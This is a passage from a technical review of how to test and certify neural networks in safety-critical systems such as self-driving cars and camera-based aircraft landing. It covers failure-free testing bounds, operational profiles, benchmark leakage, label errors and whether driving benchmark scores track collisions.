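The table uses this formula to show how much failure-free testing three requirements need for a final confidence of 95%. In each case, the goal is 100 times stricter than the requirement.

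| Prior confidence in the goal | Taxiway (encounters) | Road deaths (miles) | One failure in a billion hours (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,900 | 273 million | 3 billion |
| 80% | 7,900 | 144 million | 1.6 billion |
| 90% | 3,800 | 69 million | 750 million |
| 94% | 970 | 18 million | 195 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. The table supports this for road deaths, because the 18 million miles required is less than Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven by 2020. But in that row the assessor was already 94% confident before any driving, so the driving added very little confidence. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the amount of testing is still impossible even with that prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues accept that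 some targets will remain unreachable.

The method therefore depends on having good reasons for the prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 94% takes 15 successes out of 15, and each "success" must be a system already known to meet the goal. No developer of safety-critical networks has such a record. A more promising basis for the prior, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means.

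Their model also treats miles as independent and the failure rate as constant. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. The assessor must then also state how likely the tests are to be correlated.

### Testing where failures are likely

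Rare-event sampling reduces the number of tests needed by concentrating them on conditions where failures are more common. In importance sampling, the best-known version, engineers draw test cases from a distribution $q(x)$ that favours difficult inputs. They then multiply each failure by $\Pr_X(x)/q(x)$, the ratio of how often the input occurs in use to how often it occurs in the tests. If low sun occurs in 1% of encounters but makes up half the tests, each miss in low sun counts as 0.02 of a miss.

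Testing only the conditions in which a system fails can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose the sign detector fails only in low sun, which affects 1% of encounters. It can then miss 2% of signs in low sun and still meet the overall limit of 0.0002. Showing that it meets this limit takes 150 failure-free encounters in low sun instead of 15,000 in all conditions.

The smaller number of tests is enough only if engineers already know that the detector is reliable in ordinary light. Otherwise, they have to test that too. If they assign half of the allowed failure rate to each condition, they need 300 failure-free encounters in low sun and about 30,000 in ordinary light, twice the original number. Importance sampling works well when engineers already know roughly where the failures are. It also requires the true frequency of each condition, and weighting the results cannot reveal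 failures in conditions that were never sampled.

### Scenarios or miles

Developers of self-driving cars mostly favour scenario-based testing. They divide driving into types of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and test each type deliberately, often in a simulator. In mile-based testing, the car encounters each situation only as often as it arises in ordinary driving.

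Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the two as ways of finding and fixing faults. In their simplest model, a car has one fault, which causes a failure with probability $q$ in a randomly chosen situation. If testing reveals the fault, engineers remove it completely. The expected failure probability after $t$ tests is then

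$$q(1-q)^t \ \text{ for miles,} \qquad q\prod_{i}(1-d_i)^{t_i} \ \text{ for scenarios,}$$

where $t_i$ is the number of tests of situation type $i$ and $d_i$ is the chance that one of them reveals the fault. If the fault is equally easy to find in every type, scenario-based testing wins only when its tests reveal the fault more often than random driving does, that is, when $d > q$.

When a fault affects a single type of situation, the better method depends on how common that type is. Suppose there are 10,000 tests and a fault that causes failure in 2% of situations of one type. Scenario-based testing that divides the tests equally among 100 types includes 100 tests of that type and has an 87% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up 0.1% of ordinary driving, mile-based testing includes about ten such situations and has an 18% chance. If it makes up 10% of driving, mile-based testing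 includes about 1,000 and is almost certain to find the fault.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. In this example, though, the common fault causes 100 times as many failures as the rare one, so overlooking it is much worse. A count of the faults found would not show that difference.

The model assumes that a repair removes one fault and creates no others. That is optimistic for ordinary software, and more so for a network, because retraining changes weights that affect its behavior in many situations.

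Finding faults is also a different task from showing that a requirement is met. Mile-based testing draws situations from the operational profile, so the failure-free bound applies directly. Scenario-based testing supports such a claim only if engineers know how common each type is and can combine the results:

$$\theta=\sum_i \theta_i\,Op_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the failure probability within type $i$, and $Op_i$ is that type's share of actual driving. A developer can cover every type on a list without learning these shares, and so still not know the remaining risk.

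Simulated tests also require checking that the simulator gives about the same failure rate as the road. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near misses in 500 road situations (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the rates differ by no more than two percentage points, and the simulator fails because these results don't provide it. An improved version passes, and they then use it for 50,000 runs.

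This check works for near misses because they are common. Two percentage points is 100 times the failure rate allowed for the taxiway, and 500 real encounters would probably contain no misses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with rare failures and say that trust in a simulator must then also rest on evidence about its physical models and how it was developed.

### A certificate from random disturbances

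*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using statistical testing for regulatory certification. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the disturbances that the network must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then has to show that the network stays within the limit, which doesn't require access to its weights.

The test uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For one correctly classified image, RoMA generates many randomly disturbed copies and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution, after a transformation if necessary. If they do, it uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would cross the failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in a category, such as images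 with pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the total is below the authority's limit.

RoMA uses the normal curve to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear among the disturbed copies. This estimate is sound only if the curve is accurate far beyond the observed data, which a check on the bulk of the data cannot establish. Levy and Perl themselves warn that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

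The evidence so far comes from earlier studies. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. For a language model tested with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%, even though the data were not normally distributed. These results are good for measuring ordinary error rates, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl choose for their main example, an emergency braking system. For that system, they work through the procedure but report no measured results.

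Hoeffding's inequality makes the target even harder to verify. Even if every sampled image had an estimated failure probability of zero, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about $2.3\times10^{18}$ images. At a billion images per second, the test would take 73 years. The failure-free bound needs about 4.6 billion independent tests for the same limit and confidence, so much of the required sample size comes from the choice of inequality.

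The certificate also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in ten on undisturbed images could still pass if glare and scratches did not change its correct answers. A developer would need to test the miss rate on undisturbed images separately, with a sample large enough to show that the rate is within the required limit.

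## When does a test set represent the conditions of use?

The failure-free bound assumes that test cases occur in the same proportions as in actual use. Suppose a detector gets 1% of daytime images wrong and 10% of night images. On a test set with 5% night images, its error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. In a vehicle that does 40% of its driving at night, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. Adding test images in the same proportions would make the 1.45% estimate more precise but would not move it toward 4.6%.

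### Which conditions, and how often

This detector's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work safely, includes both day and night. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain that such a domain specifies the permitted range of each parameter, such as altitude or time of day. It also specifies how the parameters depend on each other, as landing speed depends on the weather.

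The 40% share of night driving is instead part of the operational profile, which *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes as "which demands occur and how frequently".

A description of the domain can be precise and still contain no frequencies. Christensen and colleagues derive a domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which is 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 further away. The functions combine into a single score for any new condition $x$:

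$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold that engineers set using held-out data. Before scoring, the method merges near-identical records, so a condition that an aircraft met 1,000 times counts the same as one it met once. That makes sense for drawing a boundary, but it discards how often each condition occurs, which is needed to estimate a failure probability.

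### A runway benchmark

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for aircraft that use a camera to land, with a detailed domain but no operational profile. The benchmark covers only the first stage of the landing system, in which a network draws a box around each runway in the image. Later stages find the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position from them.

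The domain is mostly geometric. The aircraft must be inside an approach cone that runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, extends 3 degrees to either side of the centre line, and has a vertical angle of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees. The limits on the aircraft's attitude tighten as it gets closer. It may bank by up to 30 degrees in the farthest of three segments, 15 in the middle one and 10 in the nearest.

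According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the first version of LARD allowed only one runway in position for landing, fully visible, in clear daylight without fog. It handled only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways carry 80% of commercial air traffic. For the new version, Bougacha and colleagues started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite imagery. These airports have about 980 runways.

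The dataset uses ten random camera positions per segment for each runway, rendered with five image generators (Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator). This would have produced nearly 150,000 images, but about 110,000 remained after faulty ones, such as views from below ground level, were removed. About half of the airports went into the training set and the rest into the test set, so no runway appears in both.

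This sample covers the approach cone thoroughly but does not represent actual landings. The positions are spread evenly over the permitted ranges, whereas airliners normally stay close to the centre line and descend at about 3 degrees. Every runway also counts about equally, regardless of how many aircraft use it. The generator can replay recorded flight paths, so it could produce a test set with a realistic profile. The domain still covers only good weather, partly because some image sources cannot show night or bad weather.

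The main metric, mAP50, counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. It then averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Bougacha and colleagues used it to compare two training strategies. One network learned to detect only runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft. The other also learned to detect near-boundary runways, where the aircraft was slightly outside the cone.

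| Runways that count in the test | mAP50, trained on in-domain runways only | mAP50, trained on near-boundary runways too |
|---|---|---|
| 53,610 in the domain | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| The same plus 8,178 near the boundary | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Those in the domain plus the most favourable selection near the boundary | 0.965 | 0.969 |

The ranking of the two networks reverses between the first two rows. If near-boundary runways don't count, every box around one is a false alarm, which lowers the second network's score, but if they do count, the first network's score drops because every one without a box is a miss. A detection score can't show which behaviour is safer, because that depends on how the landing system chooses between boxes when two parallel runways are in view.

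Bougacha and colleagues introduced the metric in the last row to make comparisons less sensitive to this choice. It uses a network's output to select the near-boundary runways that give the highest score. That is reasonable for comparing designs, but to test a requirement, testers have to decide in advance which runways count.

They also trained eleven networks that differed only in the source of their training images. The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. The network trained on all five sources did best on average. These results suggest that relying on a single simulator is risky. All five sources are synthetic, so the results don't show how well even the best network would do with a real camera.

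LARD 2.0 has no pass mark, and its networks serve as baselines for later work. It would be hard to derive a pass mark for mAP50 from a hazard. Durand and colleagues give a notional limit of one undetected runway in 10,000 approaches for camera-based landing, but mAP50 averages precision over levels of recall, which doesn't convert into a number of missed runways per approach.

### Modelling the profile

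*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two testers measure the accuracy of the same network. One uses mostly cat pictures and gets 94%, while the other uses mostly dog pictures and gets 86%. For Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. The right mix is easy to find here because there are only two classes.

For a driverless train, the profile includes track curvature, weather, signals and road crossings, and nobody could specify the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock's method needs less input. Engineers list the relevant objects and attributes, divide each attribute into classes, and estimate how common each class is on its own. They describe dependencies with simple functions, such as one that reduces the number of pedestrians when it rains. An algorithm then calculates the probability of every combination,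 and testers can use these probabilities to draw test cases.

Each class should be narrow enough that the network is equally likely to fail anywhere within it. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model of the profile is better than none.

The same model can correct old test results by giving each class its proper weight, but the corrected results are less precise. Suppose the day-and-night test used 1,000 images, 50 of them taken at night. Raising the weight of the night images to 40% gives the right answer on average, but its precision depends mainly on those 50 images. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 images in the right proportions.

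Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how far a test set's mix of conditions is from the mix in use. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

$$D=\tfrac12\sum_k\lvert\pi_k-\theta_k\rvert$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of condition $k$ in the test set and $\theta_k$ is its share in use. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For the day-and-night detector, $D$ is 0.35. Multiplying it by the nine-point difference between the night and day error rates gives 3.15 points, which is exactly the gap between 1.45% and 4.6%. With more than two conditions, the product of $D$ and the difference between the worst and best error rates is an upper limit on the gap.

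Engineers know the real mix of conditions only from limited observation, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine the observations with a range of prior assumptions and report an interval for $D$. In their synthetic example, which has 32 combinations of weather, road, time, traffic and speed, $D$ is between 0.001 and 0.005, and they call the test set highly representative. But the agreement seems to be built into the example. $D$ shrinks towards zero as the prior assumptions get less weight, which would happen only if the "observed" conditions had the same mix as the test set.

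Even if the distance really is 0.0045, it could be too large for estimating the probability of rare failures. If the taxiway detector always failed in the conditions missing from the test set, the test would understate its failure probability by 0.0045, more than 20 times the 0.0002 that Pai allows.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, criticize standards for requiring realistic datasets without practical guidance on collecting them. They propose instead collecting inputs likely to expose defects, so that a useful addition to the test set lowers the network's score. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but like scenario-based testing, it does not by itself measure the probability of failure in use.

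### Performance by situation

An accurate average over the profile can still hide a dangerous condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate performance estimate for each. Every success or failure updates the estimate for the situation where it occurred. If the system assigns a probability of only 80% to a situation, the case counts as 0.8 of a case for that situation, and the remaining 0.2 is divided among the alternatives. Overall performance is the weighted sum of these estimates over the profile.

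They applied this to a network that detects people in BDD100K, a large set of driving images.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.65 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.58 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.25 |

The pooled figure is almost identical to the one for clear days, so it does not show the problem in fog. The recall in fog is very uncertain because there are only 22 cases: a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, and it would be wider if several of the people appeared in the same image. Even so, the whole interval is well below the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data there.

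With so little data, the recall assumed before testing also matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog from 0.22 to 0.28 but hardly changes the estimate for clear days. The overall figure weights each situation by its share of BDD100K, so it applies to a real fleet only if the fleet drives in the same mix of conditions.

Some requirements should apply to each group separately, whatever the profile. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. If it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million, it meets the limit on average when the two groups are equally large. Wiesbrock argues that it must meet the limit for every skin colour.

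### Leakage from training data

A test set with the right mix of conditions can still give the wrong error rate. One cause is leakage, in which training gives the network information about the test cases that it would not have in use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats advice to separate training and test data by place and time.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how overlap between training and test locations affects scores on NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split that uses different parts of each city for training and testing, trained networks on the original and new splits, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. The scores are out of 100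 and reflect collisions, progress and whether the car leaves the road.

| Planner | Trained on the original split | Trained on the new split |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 |

Three results are strong evidence that the networks had memorised locations. The planner without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost the least. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. When trained on the original split, DiffusionDrive and LTF also drew stretches of road that no camera could see.

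Another team removed Pittsburgh from the training data and reached the opposite conclusion, because DrivoR's score did not drop. Their test included artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is not yet known whether the re-rendering explains the disagreement.

Whether such an overlap is a fault depends on the intended use. A robotaxi that stays on streets from its training data would also benefit from remembering them in service, so the higher score might be fair. The lower score is the relevant one for a car that people can drive anywhere.

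### Wrong labels

Label errors limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. Suppose one in 1,000 taxiway images labeled "No Entry sign" shows no sign. A perfect network would appear to miss 10 signs in 10,000 and fail a requirement of at most two. Missing labels can make the measured failure rate too low. If a sign is so hard to see that both the annotators and the network overlook it, the test doesn't count the miss.

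Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The largest change was in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Experts who checked 600 of its images found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects and that the new ones still omitted 11.6%. The average precision of the YOLOv8-L detector fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100 on the new labels.

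Some of the missing labels are not mistakes by the original annotators, because the count includes regions that KITTI deliberately marks as "don't care". The number of missing labels falls from 22,710 to 961 if it includes only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and whose identity the annotators largely agree on. Most of the disputed labels are therefore for small or ambiguous objects, and a safety requirement would have to state whether the network must detect them.

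Some label errors concern objects that matter for safety. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt (2025) checked only KITTI's pedestrians and found that 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Automatic tools cannot yet replace human checkers, since even the best missed up to 66% of these errors.

### Accidental cues

A network can also get the right answer for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images, tested this by covering the lungs in chest X-rays with a rectangle. Networks trained and tested on the covered images still detected effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. A simple model that used tabular data instead of images reached 0.72.

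Some of what remained visible may be medically relevant, because a disease can affect more than the lungs. But networks trained on complete images also did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible, which is hard to reconcile with how a doctor would read the scan. A test set from the same hospitals would contain the same cues, so using them would raise the network's score. That score could be accurate for those hospitals and still fall sharply at one with different equipment or patients.

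*CADET* (2026) tests a driving planner called SparseDrive for the same problem by measuring how much each nearby road user influences the planned path. On average, road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence as those that could not. In some frames, however, an irrelevant road user shifted the path as much as a relevant one, which an average score would not reveal.

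### Repeated tuning against the same test set

Statistical theory requires developers to keep the test set locked away until the end. Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

Reusing a test set to compare versions of a network can make an unsafe version pass. Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of the taxiway network on the same 500 images, and every version has a true miss rate of 13%, above the 12.4% that the safety objective permits. If their errors vary independently, the best-scoring version will miss only about 9% of signs on the test and so meet Pai's pass mark of 10%. Versions of one network tend to fail on the same images, which would shrink this effect. Using a fresh test set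 once, on the final version, would remove it.

Networks scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set of 2019 than on the original. Differences between the old and new images probably explain most of the drop, because the networks mostly kept their ranking. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drop, the most heavily tuned networks should have dropped the most and lost their places. This is mildly reassuring about ImageNet, whose standard test set has 50,000 images. A safety test set for a narrow task may be much smaller, which would make a lucky score more likely.

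### Equal scores, different behaviour

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data and get the same test score, yet disagree on inputs that are rare in the test set. Researchers call this underspecification. Imagine a second detector that gets 1.45% of images wrong both by day and at night. It gets the same score as the first on the test set with 5% night images, but makes less than a third as many errors in the vehicle that does 40% of its driving at night.

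The two LARD networks score almost the same, 0.965 and 0.969, on the metric that selects runways after the fact, but one correctly detects 4,632 of the near-boundary runways and the other 7,808. However, these networks had different training targets, and underspecification usually refers to networks that differ only by chance. Poh and colleagues trained LTF three times on each split, changing only the random starting point. The measured gap between the splits ranged from 2.8 to 4.9 points, depending on the pair of runs compared.

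Evidence about one training run is therefore weak evidence about another, which is one more reason to restart the count of tests after retraining.

### Why rankings survive and error rates do not

Hardt's view that rankings are more reliable than scores also rests on results from ImageNot, a dataset built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in everything else. The main model architectures of the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

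The driving results fit this view. The four planners that Poh and colleagues compare rank in the same order on both splits, although DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.2. The label corrections fit it less well. Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable. That is fair for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, but on KITTI the detector Grounding DINO rises from fourth place to first.

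Rankings tend to stay the same when a fault shifts every network's score by a similar amount, because the differences between scores change little. But the shift can still move a score across a fixed pass mark. If NAVSIMv1 had a pass mark of 85, DiffusionDrive would pass when trained on the original split and fail when trained on the new one, though it ranks second on both.

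## Do scores on driving benchmarks track road safety?

A driving benchmark could serve as a safety test if networks with better scores also had fewer crashes on the road. Nobody seems to have published both a benchmark score and a road crash rate for the same driving system, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies compare detection scores with collisions in a simulator, and others compare scores on recorded drives with scores in a simulator. Crash records exist for driverless taxis, but the benchmark scores of their driving systems are unknown.

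### How benchmarks score object detectors

Driving benchmarks judge a detected box $D$ by its overlap with the labelled box $G$, as LARD 2.0 does for runways. The usual measure is a ratio called intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|D\cap G|}{|D\cup G|}$$

A detection usually counts as correct if the ratio of overlap to union between the predicted and true boxes is at least 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the benchmark. A predicted box of the right size that is off by a fifth of its length has a ratio of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so it passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

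The numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses give precision $P$ and recall $R$. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. Detectors also attach a confidence to each box, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all $N$ classes of object, such as cars and pedestrians:

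$$\text{AP}_c=\int_0^1 P_c(R)\,dR, \qquad \text{mAP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\text{AP}_c$$

None of these formulas includes speed or distance. A detector that finds nine cars out of ten with no false alarms has an F1 score of 0.95, whether the car it misses is parked 50 metres away or about to cross the self-driving car's path.

### Weighting misses by danger

In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) adapt an example from KITTI, increasing the speeds so that a collision would follow. The detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. Its safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course.

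Their metric starts from an ordinary detection score but requires a more accurate box when the object is close. It then predicts where the car and every object will be during the time the car needs to brake. If a missed object would come closer than a minimum safe distance, the metric multiplies the score by a factor for the likely harm. The factor depends on the impact speed and on whether the other road user has a crumple zone. It is 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. Late detection also lowers the score, although a delay of 0.1 seconds has no effect and a delay longer than the braking time reduces the score to zero.

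On KITTI, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, propose a simpler metric that drops detection delay, which they consider too closely correlated with collisions to count separately. It mainly uses time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the object and the car would meet. Each object gets a criticality between 0 and 1:

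$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{3(\text{TTC}-2.5)}}$$

This is about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. A pedestrian within about five or six metres always gets a 1. Multiplying a missed object's criticality by the severity of the possible collision, which comes from statistical models of crash injuries, gives its weight $w$. The object safety score is then

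$$S=1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+\sum_{i\ge2}w_i}{16c_0+4c_1+\sum_{i\ge2}c_i}$$

with the worst case first, so that one dangerous miss outweighs many good detections. In the ten-car example, let the crossing car have a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9, and let the parked cars have a criticality of 0. Missing the crossing car gives a score of 0.1, and missing a parked car gives 1.

Gamerdinger and colleagues demonstrate the difference at a simulated intersection, where the detector never finds a car approaching from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93. This shows that the formula works as intended, but not how often real detectors make such errors, because the researchers generated the detections with a statistical sensor model, which let them create dangerous misses on purpose.

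The numbers 16 and 4 are design choices, and so are the verbal grades. In both papers, a score of 0.5 means a low probability of minor injuries, but Volk and colleagues call that score "good" and Gamerdinger and colleagues call it "bad". Neither paper compares its scores with how often cars crash.

### Detection scores and simulated collisions

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do make such a comparison in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. A predicted box too close to the car may cause needless braking, while one too far away may cause a crash. Ordinary overlap penalises both errors equally, but their metric, USC, treats them differently. It is the product of two parts. One is the share of the object, as seen from the car, that the predicted box covers. The other compares the predicted and true distances to the object's nearest point and visible corners, and gives full marks if the box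 puts none of them too far away. They average USC with the standard detection score of nuScenes, a large collection of recorded city drives, and call the result NDS-USC.

An earlier study measured how closely four metrics track a car's collision rate in a closed-loop simulator, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
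| mAP | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.806 |
| USC averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Squaring these correlations shows that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate and NDS-USC for about 86%. That is good evidence for using the new metric to choose between detectors. The 2026 paper doesn't report a margin of error or how many detectors the correlations are based on, so the small difference between the middle two rows may be due to chance.

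A correlation between benchmark scores and collisions is not enough to calculate how many collisions a higher score would prevent. Liao and colleagues attempt this calculation for an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year, where roadside sensors would raise a detection score by 7.5 points. They multiply the 7.5 points by an assumed correlation of 0.8 and by the ratio of two standard deviations, 2.34 collisions to 5 points. They conclude that the sensors would prevent 2.81 collisions a year, though they say the estimate depends on strong assumptions. But 2.34 is the square root of 5.48, which measures the chance variation in one year's count rather than the difference in collisions between better and worse detectors. The same calculation for a single month predicts that the sensors would prevent 0.81 collisions when only 0.46 are expected, which is impossible.

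In a more informative experiment, they retrained SparseDrive, which plans a path directly from camera images, with a heavier penalty for errors on the near side of an object. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a leaderboard using that score would have ranked the safer version lower. However, the collisions were with recorded traffic, which could not react to the car.

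A car that detects every object perfectly can still crash because of mistakes in its planner. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator that imitates everyday traffic. The planner was given the true position of every surrounding object, so the car would have had a perfect score on any detection metric. It still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the paper's figure for human drivers, though the exact rate depends on how realistic the simulator is.

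### Recorded drives and closed-loop tests

Benchmarks for planners either use recorded drives or let the network drive in a simulator. On a recorded drive, the benchmark scores the path the network proposes, but the recording continues unchanged. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that such tests cannot measure errors that build up over time, interaction with other road users, or recovery from a mistake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that they often penalise a valid path for differing from the human driver's. Simulator (closed-loop) results are also limited, because they depend on the simulator's physics and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

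The traditional score for recorded drives is the average distance between the planned path and the human's. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, cite a simple network that matched the best results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. They also compared the average distance with closed-loop scores for seven planners and report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of results they print give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

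NAVSIM, the benchmark on which Poh and colleagues found overlapping locations, also uses recorded drives but scores safety more directly:

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,C+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area. Failing either can reduce a scene's score to zero. The other terms are time to collision, comfort and progress along the route.

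Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. The table shows some of the results they collected.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive Driving Score | Routes without infractions |
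|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 16% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |
| SimLingo | – | 86.0 | 67% |
| DiffRefiner | – | 87.1 | 71% |

For the eight planners with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.90. That is much better than the correlation for distance from the human path, but with only eight pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The progress term alone has a correlation of 0.83, and the collision term only 0.45. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, so they differ too little for its low correlation to show that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

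SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best collision score of the eight but ranks fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But Bench2Drive has two sets of rules, and they say the set used for these results reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive may instead have lost points by running out of time or blocking the road. Checking this would require looking at its individual routes.

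The other set of rules multiplies the Driving Score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction. A car that finishes a route with two of these infractions scores 49, lower than the 50 given to a car that finishes after hitting a pedestrian. A safety requirement would need separate limits for collisions and delays.

Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo finding that gives more support for testing on recorded drives. Within one family of network designs, errors on recorded data and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular way as training increases, but this relationship does not hold between families. A developer can therefore trust recorded drives more when comparing versions of one planner than when comparing different designs.

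### End-to-end and vision-language driving models

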